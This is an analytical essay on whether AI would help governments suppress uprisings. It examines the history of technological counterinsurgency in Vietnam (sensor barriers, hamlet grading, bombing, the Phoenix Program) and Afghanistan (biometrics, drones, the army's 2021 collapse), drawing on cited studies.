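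*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that, in the long run, AI would leave many authoritarian governments with more redundant and disaffected citizens. These governments rely on output or performance legitimacy, meaning that people put up with them because the economy grows, and AI promises growth partly by reducing the need for human labour. The paper also expects autonomous AI agents to be hard for regimes to control, and possibly seditious. However, people who lose their jobs to machines can no longer threaten to strike, even though they have more reason to rebel.

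Another commenter on the post doubts that extreme centralisation could last, because such governments fill up with flatterers, drive out the talent they need, create powerful subordinates whenever they delegate, and collapse in disputes over succession. That may be right, but the decay could take decades, and the commenter adds that short-lived regimes killed enormous numbers of people in the twentieth century.

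### The argument from history, in premises

Behind the popular version and most of the careful ones is an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States had overwhelming technological superiority.
2. It failed to defeat the insurgents.
3. It failed because of something that AI would not change.
4. A home government facing an uprising would have the same problem.

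So a home government with AI should expect to fail too, or at least to have a very hard time.

Hardly anyone denies the first two premises. Even Smith, who expects drones to end the age of people power, wrote in a passage quoted by Asia Times that with the AK-47 "guerrilla armies can still defy the mightiest nations on Earth". The two premises establish only that superior technology does not guarantee victory. To make a prediction about AI, a sceptic also needs the third and fourth premises, which people who cite Vietnam as if it settled the matter usually leave unstated.

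The two premises also have to be true of the same cause. It's no use finding one cause that AI wouldn't change and a different one that a home government would share. The usual explanations of the American failures include sanctuary, which is territory, usually across a border, where insurgents can rest, train and resupply out of their enemy's reach. They fare quite differently on the two tests:

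| Proposed cause of failure | Would AI leave it unchanged? | Would a home government face it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans couldn't tell insurgents from civilians | Doubtful, since surveillance is aimed at this | Yes, though with better records and local knowledge |
| The Americans could give up and go home | Mostly, though cheap machines might let them stay longer | No |
| Insurgents had sanctuary abroad | Largely, unless machines could seal the border | Only with a weak or hostile neighbour |
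| The allied government lacked legitimacy | Yes, though a ruler with enough machines might need less of it | Often |
| The allied government's soldiers stopped fighting | Yes if AI assists them, no if it replaces them | Yes |

The United States could withdraw from the countries where it fought insurgents. However much of the history this explains, it doesn't support the sceptics' case, because a government facing an uprising at home can't withdraw. Legitimacy is their strongest reason for thinking insurgents would still be hard to defeat. Soldiers' unwillingness to suppress an uprising is also a good reason, for as long as governments need soldiers.

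The identification problem is the most contested of the listed causes. Meserole cites evidence from Iraq, in *Small Wars, Big Data* by Berman, Felter and Shapiro, that insurgent violence fell as mobile phone networks spread, apparently because phones let civilians inform on insurgents easily and anonymously. The Taliban and Boko Haram repeatedly attacked phone towers, even though they could have used the phones themselves. So a fairly simple technology eased this problem for governments, and AI might ease it further.

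Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI succeeds because of the institutions around it, and that war is too complex and uncertain to provide the same conditions. This argument is stronger for a foreign battlefield than for a country whose government already runs the phone exchanges and the tax office, although those institutions may stop working during an uprising.

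The war in Gaza is good evidence that speed can't make up for bad criteria in choosing targets. In *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (War on the Rocks, 2025), the security scholar Muhanad Seloom writes that Israeli software merged phone records, social networks and intercepted messages to nominate people as targets, and that by some accounts officers approved a nomination in as little as 20 seconds. The software applied bad criteria, such as treating men of military age as militants, faster and to more people. Seloom concludes that this kind of counterinsurgency "does not solve the problem it claims to solve". Gaza is weaker evidence about a police state that has years to refine its lists and can arrest people instead of bombing them, and Seloom warns that the same systems could link cameras to detention squads at home.

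Even if all four premises are true, AI could make uprisings easier to suppress and still leave many governments unable to suppress them. The Afghan government lost despite American aircraft, but it might well have fallen years earlier without them.

### Where the two camps part

Both camps accept that insurgents have beaten far better-equipped armies, and that machines which obey every order would be something new. Their disagreements come down to a few points:

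- Why the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and in particular whether better information would have saved it.
- Whether those wars resemble a government fighting at home, which knows the country better and can't leave.
- Whether rulers would still need soldiers who might refuse, and how often refusal has really stopped them.
- Whether surveillance can pick out the few people who will act from the many who are merely unhappy.
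- Whether cheap drones and AI help rebels as much as they help governments.
- Whether a ruler with enough machines could do without the population's work and consent, and what he would be willing to do to people he no longer needed.

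## Sensors, computers and bombing in the Vietnam War

People who think technology fails against insurgents usually cite Vietnam first. The example needs some care, because a regular army with tanks, rather than guerrillas, won the war's last campaign. But for most of the war the United States was fighting guerrillas, and it put a great deal of money and scientific talent into finding them with machines.

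The Geneva Accords of 1954 divided Vietnam into a communist north and a non-communist south, whose government in Saigon depended on American support. Southern communists, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, began an insurgency, and North Vietnam sent them supplies and then soldiers. The United States sent about 200,000 troops in 1965, had more than half a million in the country at the peak in 1969, and withdrew in January 1973. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that American aircraft dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary until 1968, had run the Ford Motor Company, and he brought in young analysts who believed that a war, like a company, could be managed with data and computers.

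### Igloo White and the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam sent soldiers and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through neighbouring Laos. About 12,000 soldiers made the journey in 1964, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*, and the number doubled in each of the next two years.

By 1966 McNamara had decided that bombing North Vietnam wasn't stopping this traffic. A group of university scientists called the Jasons agreed, and proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors instead. The generals disliked the idea. William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, objected that no fence works unless soldiers cover it with fire, and that this might tie down a battalion every mile or so. McNamara went ahead anyway. The military never finished the ground barrier inside Vietnam, but the part in Laos, Igloo White,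 began operating in late 1967. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how it worked.

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive. The network had about 20,000 sensors. Some were microphones that hung from trees by parachute, and others were spikes in the ground that picked up vibrations from trucks and people. Their signals were too weak to reach the control centre in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. At the centre, two of the most powerful IBM computers then available stored maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. As a convoy set off one sensor after another, analysts could work out its speed and direction and predict where it would be next. The Vietnam War Commemoration (2019) explains that staff checked each target before they alerted commanders, who sent the closest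 attack aircraft. The aircraft might arrive within five minutes. The sensors showed roughly which stretch of road the trucks were on, but not where each truck was, so the pilots used weapons that covered the whole area.

Wind, thunder and frogs caused false alarms. The sensors' batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to drop replacements. The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and fooled others by driving animals up the trail. They also hung buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to confuse a chemical sensor that detected sweat and urine.

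McNamara had told President Lyndon Johnson that the whole barrier would cost about $1 billion. The Spotter Up blog article *Operation Igloo White* puts the cost of development alone at $1 billion to $1.7 billion.

The number of trucks the bombing destroyed is disputed. The Air Force reported 6,000 destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Senate staff pointed out that the last figure exceeded the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. They reported that most officials reduced the Air Force's claims by about 30 percent, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reduced them by 75 percent. Those reductions put the 1970–71 total at about 14,000 or 5,000. An Air Force historian, Eduard Mark, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported, which makes them more believable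 but doesn't prove them. It is unknown how many of the trucks were hit because of the sensors, since the gunships that were best at destroying trucks mostly found their own targets.

Whatever the true number, a great many trucks got through. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after driving the length of the trail undetected. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history, concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy. He attributes this to jungle cover, the limits of the technology, poor knowledge of the trail, the resilience of the North Vietnamese and their control over the pace of the war.

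Better sensing could plausibly have dealt with the first three. A modern drone that can detect a truck in the dark and hit it wouldn't need to bomb a whole stretch of road. Better sensing would have done less about North Vietnam's resilience. By 1965 about 80,000 labourers were working on the trail, building up to two miles of new road a day in good weather, and North Vietnam's allies replaced the lost trucks. A better system would have increased the losses on every delivery, but it is hard to say how large those losses would have had to be before the North gave up.

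Igloo White is also weak evidence about insurgents. It targeted an army's supply line through jungle, where a truck moving at night very probably belonged to the enemy. Finding a guerrilla among his neighbours is a different and probably harder problem. Sensors worked well against regular troops in early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged the American base at Khe Sanh. Even the Marines, who had strongly opposed the barrier, acknowledged this.

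### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Inside South Vietnam, where the insurgents lived in or near villages, the Americans tried to determine who controlled each place. In 1967 they and the South Vietnamese began the Hamlet Evaluation System, which covered every hamlet, a cluster of houses smaller than a village. An American adviser in each district graded its hamlets, typically about 36, from A to E for security. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, calls these advisers "embodied sensors", since their reports were the computers' only source of data. David Donovan, who saw the system at work during his tour of duty, wrote that overworked advisers rushed the job or left it to subordinates, and raised the grades over time to show progress. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets.

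The military then hired a consulting firm to replace the advisers' overall judgement with a formula. From July 1969 advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the local economy, some monthly and some quarterly. A computer grouped most of the answers into 19 topics. For each topic it started by treating the five grades as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule, a standard formula, to update the probabilities after each answer. The grades ran from A, worth five points, to E, worth one. If a hamlet had a 60 percent chance of being an A and a 40 percent chance of being a B, its score was 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, which the computer rounded up to an A. If the chances were 45 and 55 percent, the score was 4.45 and the hamlet got a B. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade. Military planners received no other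 score for individual hamlets.

The formula was less objective than it sounds, because its probabilities came from officers' estimates. The designers asked officers how likely each answer would be in a very secure hamlet, a fairly secure one, and so on. The estimates varied widely, so the designers discarded the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

Donovan's charge that advisers inflated the grades may not apply to the later system, since Dell and Querubin found that scores tended to get worse in the period they studied. A more basic problem was that each grade described a hamlet rather than its individual residents. An adviser could report that a guerrilla squad was active nearby without knowing which of the farmers belonged to it. The single letter also left out much of what the advisers had reported. Gregory Daddis, a historian who has criticised the war's statistics, thinks the data collectors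 worked hard enough, but that their superiors relied on the summaries without asking what they implied about policy. Hunt writes in *New Directions* that Richard Nixon's White House considered the system's findings vague and knew that people were sceptical of claims based on them. The Air Force nevertheless used the grades to help decide where to bomb.

### What the bombing did

Commanders planned more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam in advance, according to a quota, rather than in response to current intelligence. A hamlet's grade was one factor in their planning. The bombs were also inaccurate. Half of those dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target, which is close enough to hit a village but not a particular house.

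Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, compared who controlled more than 10,000 hamlets in July and December 1969, and counted the air raids within two kilometres of each hamlet in September. They compared bombed and unbombed hamlets that had started under the same level of control, because aircraft hit hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, which would have made a simple comparison misleading. Of the hamlets under full Viet Cong control in July, 74 percent of the bombed ones were still under full Viet Cong control in December, against 51 percent of the unbombed ones. Of those under moderate Viet Cong control, 39 percent of the bombed hamlets and nearly 50 percent of the unbombed ones had moved towards the government. After adjusting for the strength of each side nearby,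 and for terrain, wealth and population, they estimated that ten raids made a hamlet under moderate government control about 11 percentage points more likely to become contested.

The bombed hamlets might have been moving towards the Viet Cong anyway. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. They matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, and they used control of the hamlets in July and August to predict the bombing in September, then estimated the effect of the predicted bombing. The second method works only if, after accounting for control in September, control in July and August affected control in December solely through the bombing. Dell and Querubin doubt this, probably rightly, because the insurgents' strength in July could have affected their strength in December in many other ways.

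Their own study has a better design, which relies on how the computer rounded scores. Two hamlets with almost the same answers could get different grades if their scores fell on either side of a rounding threshold. Planners never saw the unrounded scores, and they bombed the lower-graded hamlet more. In the following quarter, the share of months in which bombs or shells landed near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average share was 28 percent. The two groups had been similar beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them out, hamlets just below a threshold were bombed no more than those just above it.

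Compared with no bombing, the average amount of bombing made it 27 percentage points more likely that a hamlet's village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, and 25 points more likely that the Viet Cong's political organisation was active there. It made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes regularly, and it reduced access to primary schools. These estimates are imprecise, and the statistical margin for the guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points. But military records and opinion surveys show effects in the same direction, so a quirk of the hamlet data is unlikely to explain the result. Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and led to more bombing.

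Kocher and colleagues explain why this kind of violence can help rebels. A villager who expects to be punished only if he helps the Viet Cong has a reason not to help them. If bombs fall on everyone in the area, staying out of the war makes him no safer, and he may be safer with the guerrillas. They acknowledge that indiscriminate violence doesn't always have this effect, and cite a study of Russian shelling in Chechnya that found fewer rebel attacks afterwards.

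Dell and Querubin measured only the effect of strikes that planners ordered because of a grade. When planners had detailed intelligence about a valuable target, they would have attacked it whatever the grade, so those strikes don't affect the estimates. The study is strong evidence that bombing populated areas on thin information backfires. For the argument about AI, it matters just as much that the study didn't test what would have happened if the Americans had known which people to attack and had been able to hit only them.

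Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting on the ground. In the northernmost region, the US Marines put small units into villages alongside local militias and built schools and clinics. The Army, in the region to the south, relied on raids and heavy firepower. In hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, armed Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to be present on the Marine side. The average likelihood across these hamlets was only 32 percent, so the direction of this estimate is more reliable than its size. People in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans, although this comparison used a wider area because the survey covered few hamlets near the boundary. The Viet Cong's political organisation, however, was about equally active on both sides.

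The comparison suggests that soldiers who lived among the population could keep armed guerrillas away more effectively than soldiers who arrived with more firepower and left. But it cannot separate the effect of the Marines' presence in the villages from the effects of their schools and their restraint with artillery. The finding fits Quinlivan's point that counterinsurgency is mostly guarding places, though guarding the villages this way took a lot of Marines.

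### Phoenix and the files on suspects

The Phoenix Program was the main attempt to target individuals. The CIA helped to set it up in 1967 to break what the Americans called the Viet Cong infrastructure, the political cadres who collected taxes, recruited fighters and spread propaganda. District offices pooled reports from informers, prisoners, police and soldiers into files on suspected cadres. South Vietnamese police and paramilitary units, often with American advisers, then tried to capture or kill them, or persuade them to defect. Computers helped with the records. The National Archives in Washington holds files from one system, the National Police Infrastructure Analysis Subsystem, including a gazetteer named after both the Hamlet Evaluation System and the Viet Cong infrastructure.

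In principle this was selective violence, which avoided the indiscriminate killing that made the bombing backfire. But the files were only as reliable as the people who supplied the information. An informer could denounce a personal enemy, and a suspect with money could buy his release. Officials also had quotas, which encouraged them to count minor helpers and innocent people as cadres. Kocher and colleagues note that even a government that wants to be selective can end up with many innocent victims, because people who aren't fighters are easier to find and kill.

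American officials counted more than 80,000 people as "neutralised" from 1968 to 1972, about 26,000 of them killed. These totals are weak evidence of how well the files worked, because most of the dead were killed in ordinary military operations, not in raids on people named in the files. The programme does seem to have hurt the Viet Cong, as several communist leaders told the journalist Stanley Karnow after the war that it had done them serious damage. But in the hamlets Dell and Querubin studied, the Viet Cong's political organisation was still active about a quarter of the time in the last years of the American war.

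The insurgents were better at finding their enemies. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) found from the hamlet data that killings of civilians followed the pattern of territorial control, and that the insurgents relied on selective violence. They had people in the villages who could tell them whom to kill. The Viet Cong also had sympathisers in almost every branch of the South Vietnamese army, which must have made it hard to keep a list of suspects secret.

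Phoenix is the closest this war came to what enthusiasts for AI surveillance have in mind, and it partly supports their case. Software that checked an informer's story against phone records and travel might have caught some of the false accusations, but it could have done little about officials who knowingly used false reports.

### How far the insurgency had declined

The Viet Cong suffered heavy losses in the Tet Offensive of early 1968, when communist forces attacked towns and cities across the South, and never fully recovered. Kocher and colleagues describe 1969 as a period of apparent success for the government. The Viet Cong launched few attacks in June and July, an autumn campaign achieved little, and captured documents show the communist command's frustration. By 1971 the government controlled most hamlets. From mid-1969 to 1973, the Viet Cong fully controlled only about 3 percent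 of hamlets in an average month.

These figures come from a system with known faults, and guerrillas were still present in many hamlets they didn't control, but the change is too large to dismiss. Kocher and colleagues' results are consistent with the view that the change came from moving away from indiscriminate violence and towards occupying the hamlets, and they conclude that the bombing slowed this change. The United States and Saigon had therefore gone a long way towards suppressing the southern insurgency by the time the Americans left, mostly with soldiers and militiamen who stayed in the villages.

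### Why South Vietnam fell

North Vietnam's regular army conquered the South, which the guerrillas had not managed to do. It invaded in March 1972 but did not overrun the South, and Nalty calls that campaign a setback for the North. It attacked again in the spring of 1975, with tanks and heavy artillery, and took Saigon on 30 April after less than two months.

Sensors and accurate weapons work best against a conventional army like this one, because a column of tanks can't be mistaken for civilians. Better ones might well have stopped the 1975 offensive, but only if someone had been there to use them. The South Vietnamese never took over the American sensor network, and in 1973 Congress had banned further American combat in the region. A government facing an uprising at home would not usually have to stop an invasion as well, because few rebels have a neighbouring state's army ready to invade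 for them.

Sanctuary in Laos and Cambodia kept both the guerrillas and the regular army supplied. A 1962 agreement made Laos officially neutral. The United States withdrew its troops, but North Vietnam left about 6,000 there and kept using the trail. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, American officials avoided a large campaign in Laos because they feared it would bring down the country's fragile government. The Laotian government wanted limits on the bombing. Igloo White was partly a substitute for the ground troops that the United States could not send.

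Ground attacks had mixed results. American and South Vietnamese troops captured large stocks of weapons and rice in Cambodia in 1970, and the South Vietnamese attacked the trail in Laos in 1971. A wartime Air Force report from Project CHECO compares the two operations. The attackers claimed about as many enemy dead in Laos as in Cambodia, but by some estimates captured far fewer supplies, and the South Vietnamese lost many more men before the North Vietnamese drove them out. Better sensing and targeting would have made the sanctuary less useful by destroying more of what came through it, but North Vietnam could still have rested and rebuilt its forces in places where its enemies were unable or unwilling to hold ground.

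The United States lost the will to continue before North Vietnam did. Better technology might have delayed this by reducing American casualties or producing results that voters could see. But it could not have given the United States as much reason to fight over South Vietnam as the communists had. A government facing an uprising in its own country can't withdraw, so it would not be defeated in this way.

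The government in Saigon was also weak for reasons that sensors could not have changed. Many Vietnamese saw it as the heir to French colonial rule, while the communists had led the fight for independence. The elections planned for 1956 never took place, partly because the United States expected Ho Chi Minh, the communist leader, to win by a landslide. Dell and Querubin's estimates suggest that bombing did considerable harm to the government's tax collection, schools and reputation. More accurate targeting would have prevented some of that harm, but many of the government's own people and soldiers would still have had little wish to defend it.

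## Drones, biometrics and the collapse of the Afghan army

The Taliban won the war in Afghanistan without a regular army like North Vietnam's to finish it for them, and against far better technology than the Viet Cong had faced. By the end, the United States had drones that could watch a house for hours, bombs accurate enough to hit it, and a large database of Afghans' fingerprints. This technology didn't save the government in Kabul, which is a reason to doubt that better sensors would have saved South Vietnam.

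The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 because the Taliban, who then ruled the country, had sheltered al-Qaeda, the group behind the 11 September attacks. The Taliban lost power within weeks. They regrouped, partly in Pakistan, and fought the new government and its foreign allies until they took Kabul in August 2021.

### The size of the forces

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to oversee reconstruction spending. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) puts the cost of the fighting at $763 billion and of reconstruction, to mid-2021, at $144.7 billion. Nearly $90 billion of the reconstruction money went to the Afghan army and police. SIGAR's earlier *What We Need to Learn* (2021) put the fighting at $837 billion, so these totals are rough. More than 2,450 American service members died. The Washington Examiner's *US-backed former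 Afghan government was 'a white collar criminal enterprise'* puts Afghan deaths at 66,000 troops and 48,000 civilians.

The foreign force peaked in 2011 at more than 130,000 troops from 51 countries, operating from 800 bases, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. By then President Barack Obama had agreed to expand the Afghan forces to 352,000. If all 352,000 had actually been serving, the two forces together would have come to about 16 per 1,000 people in a country of roughly 30 million, not far below the often-quoted benchmark of 20.

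By the summer of 2021, almost all the foreign troops had left. President Biden said in July that 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police faced about 75,000 Taliban. The population had grown to about 37 million, so 300,000 was about 8 per 1,000 people. The rule of 20 per 1,000 would have required 740,000.

Khalid Payenda, the government's last finance minister, thought even the 300,000 figure was far too high and the true number was 40,000 to 50,000 at best. That is little more than 1 per 1,000 inhabitants, and fewer men than the Taliban had. Atta Mohammad Noor, a former provincial governor, guessed 50,000 to 100,000. Both men had reasons to put the number low, since Payenda had fled the country days before the end and Noor wanted credit for the local militias that had fought alongside the army. SIGAR considers the real strength unclear. On any of these figures, the government that fell in August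 2021 had far fewer people than most published minimums require, so its defeat doesn't show that a fully manned force would have failed.

### A payroll with fingerprints

Corrupt officers collected the pay of "ghost" soldiers, who were invented, dead or had deserted. The Americans had tried to stop this with a computerised payroll that would tie each salary to a person's biometrics, the measurements of their fingerprints, irises and face. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) reports that by mid-June 2021 the system had biometric records for more than 97 percent of the personnel of both the defence and interior ministries.

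By 14 August, the day before Kabul fell, the Taliban had seized most of the country, but the payroll listed 112,924 police and showed 93.5 percent of them present for duty.

A fingerprint proves that a man exists and makes it harder to enrol him twice, but it doesn't show that he is still at his post. The system relied on his superiors to report his attendance, and they may have been taking his pay. American officials made spot checks until the pandemic stopped them. Shortly before the collapse, one Afghan official reportedly learned that 700 police officers were defending Kandahar City, not the 14,000 he had believed.

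Sami Sadat, a general who commanded the army corps in Helmand province, disagreed, calling the payroll "a perfect system" and saying that ghosts had stopped being a concern in the army. SIGAR's audit of 175,195 records found 7,100 duplicate and 1,009 invalid identity numbers, less than 5 percent of the total, whereas Payenda claimed that at least 80 percent of the force was imaginary. But checking identity numbers wouldn't reveal a real soldier who had gone home, because the payroll system, like the Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam, relied on what people reported.

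### Cameras, civilians and raids

The Americans also enrolled civilians in the biometric database. Soldiers with handheld scanners recorded people at checkpoints, in prisons and during raids, and analysts compared the fingerprints with those found on bombs. The New York Times reported in July 2011 that the database held records on 1.1 million Afghans, including about one in six men of fighting age. In April 2011, 475 inmates escaped through a tunnel from the main prison in Kandahar, a month after officials had scanned them. Guards at checkpoints and border crossings caught about 35 of them within days and used the scans to confirm who they were.

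Biometrics solved one part of the identification problem by showing whether a man at a checkpoint had left a fingerprint on a bomb or escaped from prison. The scanners could not distinguish a Taliban helper who had done neither from a farmer whose fingerprints were also on file. They also required guards to operate them and checkpoints that the government still controlled.

The Americans hung cameras over many bases from tethered balloons called aerostats, and used drones to follow people from house to house. Special forces used the footage to raid insurgent commanders' homes, usually at night. For years the Americans had too few drones to do much of this. Douglas Lute, a former deputy national security adviser, told SIGAR that drones, surveillance aircraft and special forces always went to Iraq first. David Barno, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005, thinks the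 war would have gone very differently without the war in Iraq. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, doubts this because she thinks the Americans who were in Afghanistan were doing harm.

Foreign troops did some of their harm by attacking the wrong people on the advice of their allies. Nick Carter, a British general, recalled that Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, had got them to "flatten a whole load of people" he wanted rid of by calling them Taliban. As a result, Carter said, "we drove people into the arms of the insurgency". The troops had the means to hit their targets, but they relied on Sherzai to identify them. A drone with a better camera would have helped them find the governor's enemies faster, but it wouldn't have shown that those people weren't Taliban.

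Brutality did sometimes keep the Taliban out. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar whom many people accused of torture and murder, kept what the American general Dan Bolger called "absolute security" by killing anyone who crossed him. This fits Hazelton's view that governments defeat insurgents by coercion and deals with local strongmen. But that security depended on Raziq himself, and the Taliban assassinated him in 2018. SIGAR concludes that across the country such allies strengthened the insurgency, because communities they had abused turned to the Taliban.

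### What air strikes were worth

American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, the most since at least 2009, and senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that their troops were recapturing territory. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, to withdraw its forces. It carried out 1,631 strikes that year, almost half of them in the two months before the signing.

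By Sadat's account, American aircraft would now attack only if Taliban fighters were shooting from within 150 metres of a checkpoint. The fighters learned to stop when a plane arrived and start again when it left to refuel. They also began to move openly and combine their small bands into larger ones. They started 45 percent more attacks in 2020 than in 2019.

The timing suggests that air power had been keeping the Taliban scattered, which mattered because scattered guerrillas can't take cities. But other things changed too. The government put its troops on the defensive and, under American pressure, released 5,000 Taliban prisoners, many of whom went back to the war.

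The strikes also hurt the government politically. People in areas held by the Taliban told researchers that bombing and night raids by Afghan intelligence units had killed and maimed many civilians and kept farmers out of their fields. For some of them, the deal that weakened the government brought their first normal life in years. A resident of Wardak province said, "The people are very happy."

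### The drone campaign in Pakistan

Some of the Taliban and much of al-Qaeda lived across the border in Pakistan, where the United States could not openly send an army. From 2004 the CIA attacked them with drones, mostly in the tribal region of Waziristan. This campaign came closer than any other of the period to a war fought remotely with machines, although Pakistani troops also fought in the region and informers helped to find targets.

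Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared drone strikes with militant violence from 2007 to 2011. Strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks and with fewer killings of tribal elders, whom militants targeted as obstacles. The data couldn't show whether the strikes drove people to join the militants, and they found no sign of long-term effects. In a passage that The American Prospect quotes, they called any reduction in terrorism "modest in scope" and expected drones to disrupt operations but not to win the war.

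In a 2018 article in *International Security*, Asfandyar Mir argued that for such a campaign to work, a government needs detailed knowledge of the population in which a group hides, and has to act on it before it goes out of date. From 2004 to 2007 the United States was bad at both in Waziristan, and al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban suffered little. From 2008 it knew much more and struck much faster, and both groups lost leaders, bases and the freedom to move. In related work, Mir and Dylan Moore found that violence fell by more than the deaths and damage from strikes could explain. Militants who thought they were being tracked stopped travelling and using their phones, and began to suspect one another of spying.

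Of all the research on this war, Mir's gives the most support to the expectation that AI will help governments, because software is good at sorting intercepted calls and acting on them quickly. It is much less clear that the militants lost support or that others didn't replace them.

Other researchers disagree about whether the strikes reduced violence at all. *Killing to Multiply?* classes the studies by Johnston and Sarbahi and by Mir and Moore as correlational. The United States may strike because it knows an attack is coming, so violence could follow a strike that did not cause it. Mahmood and Jetter (2019) tried to avoid this problem by using wind, which affects whether drones can fly but has no obvious connection to militants' plans. They studied 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016 and concluded that the strikes encouraged terrorism. Their method fails if bad weather also keeps militants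 at home for reasons unconnected with drones. Gartzke and Walsh, in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes pushed militants to move their operations into cities.

Anger at drone strikes may not be the reason a group becomes more violent after them. Aqil Shah, whose work Butt (2019) reviews, relied mainly on interviews in Pakistan and found no evidence that the strikes had significantly increased recruitment. A group can also become more violent because its new leader can't control the fighters.

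The disagreement matters less for the war in Afghanistan than it might seem. Jaeger and Siddique (2011), in *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?*, found that strikes between 2007 and 2010 had a significant effect on violence in Pakistan but none in Afghanistan. The strikes in Pakistan were also mostly in the tribal areas, while the Afghan Taliban's leaders were widely thought to live further south, around Quetta. The United States killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, with a drone in that region in 2016, but the Taliban named a successor within days, and he was still in charge when they won the war.

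Pakistan was a sanctuary, as Laos had been for the North Vietnamese, and politics again protected it more than terrain did. Washington needed Pakistani roads and airspace to supply its troops, so it could not treat Pakistan as an enemy. How much this decided the war is still under study. Congress's Afghanistan War Commission lists Pakistan's "pivotal role" among its themes, but its *Interim Report 2026* (2026) shows that it is still pressing for the release of government records. Its final report is not due until August 2027.

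### An army that needed its suppliers

In 2020 foreign donors gave the Afghan state about $8.6 billion, almost four times what it raised itself, and covered three-quarters of public spending. Corruption and fraudulent elections gave Afghans little reason to be loyal to the state. Only about 10 percent of eligible voters took part in the last presidential election, in 2019, and afterwards two candidates held rival inaugurations on the same day.

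SIGAR found that the Americans had built the army as a copy of their own, with helicopters, a computerised supply system and foreign contractors to maintain them. Afghan mechanics knew the Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopter well, and in 2017 American advisers expected them to maintain it without help by 2019. But the Pentagon was replacing it with the more complicated American Black Hawk, partly because of sanctions and parts shortages that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea. The change meant that the air force would need outside help until at least 2030.

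The Doha agreement required the contractors to leave along with the troops. Sadat said that within months 60 percent of the Black Hawks could not fly. A damaged helicopter that contractors used to repair in a day now had to go to Dubai for weeks or months. Contractors had also run the army's inventory system, partly because the Americans feared corruption. After the contractors left, Afghan officials had almost no way to see what was in the warehouses, and the army often had ammunition that nobody could locate.

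This mattered more because the government had spread its men over hundreds or thousands of small checkpoints, which the Taliban could cut off by road. American officers had for years urged President Ashraf Ghani to abandon the weakest ones. He and his commanders refused, fearing that this would make the government look weak and lead to a run of defeats. Their fear was justified, but checkpoints that could be supplied only by helicopter could not hold out once the flights stopped.

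### The surrenders of 2021

In May 2021 the Taliban overran six army bases in the northern province of Baghlan, and at least 200 soldiers surrendered. Another 26 outposts and bases in four other provinces surrendered after private talks. On 22 June the Taliban took the main border crossing with Tajikistan without firing a shot. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and within ten days the Taliban held 33 of the 34 provinces.

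Taliban fighters would cut the road to an outpost and wait for the food and ammunition to run out. In one district of Ghazni province, the soldiers had been surrounded for a week and were drinking rainwater. The Taliban then offered, in a phone call to the commander or through local elders, to let everyone live if they handed over their weapons. A district police chief in Wardak had more than ten such calls before he surrendered. Sometimes the Taliban also offered about 5,000 afghanis (roughly $60) for the journey home, which was attractive to men who hadn't been paid for months.

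Each surrender made the next more likely. A former senior official told SIGAR that when the unpaid police took the money and left, the soldiers nearby assumed the police had made a deal with the enemy and that they themselves would be slaughtered, so they ran too. In the border district of Spin Boldak, some police went on fighting because they hadn't heard that their commanders had surrendered, and the Taliban had to tell them over loudspeakers. The Taliban also posted pictures of captured headquarters online and spread a false story that the Americans had secretly agreed to hand over particular provinces.

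The soldiers behaved much as Singh describes in coups. The Doha agreement had given them all the same reason to expect defeat, because the Americans were leaving and the aircraft would leave with them. As Sadat put it, the average soldier switched to "survival mode". Afghan factions had changed sides in the same way in 2001, when the Taliban looked beaten.

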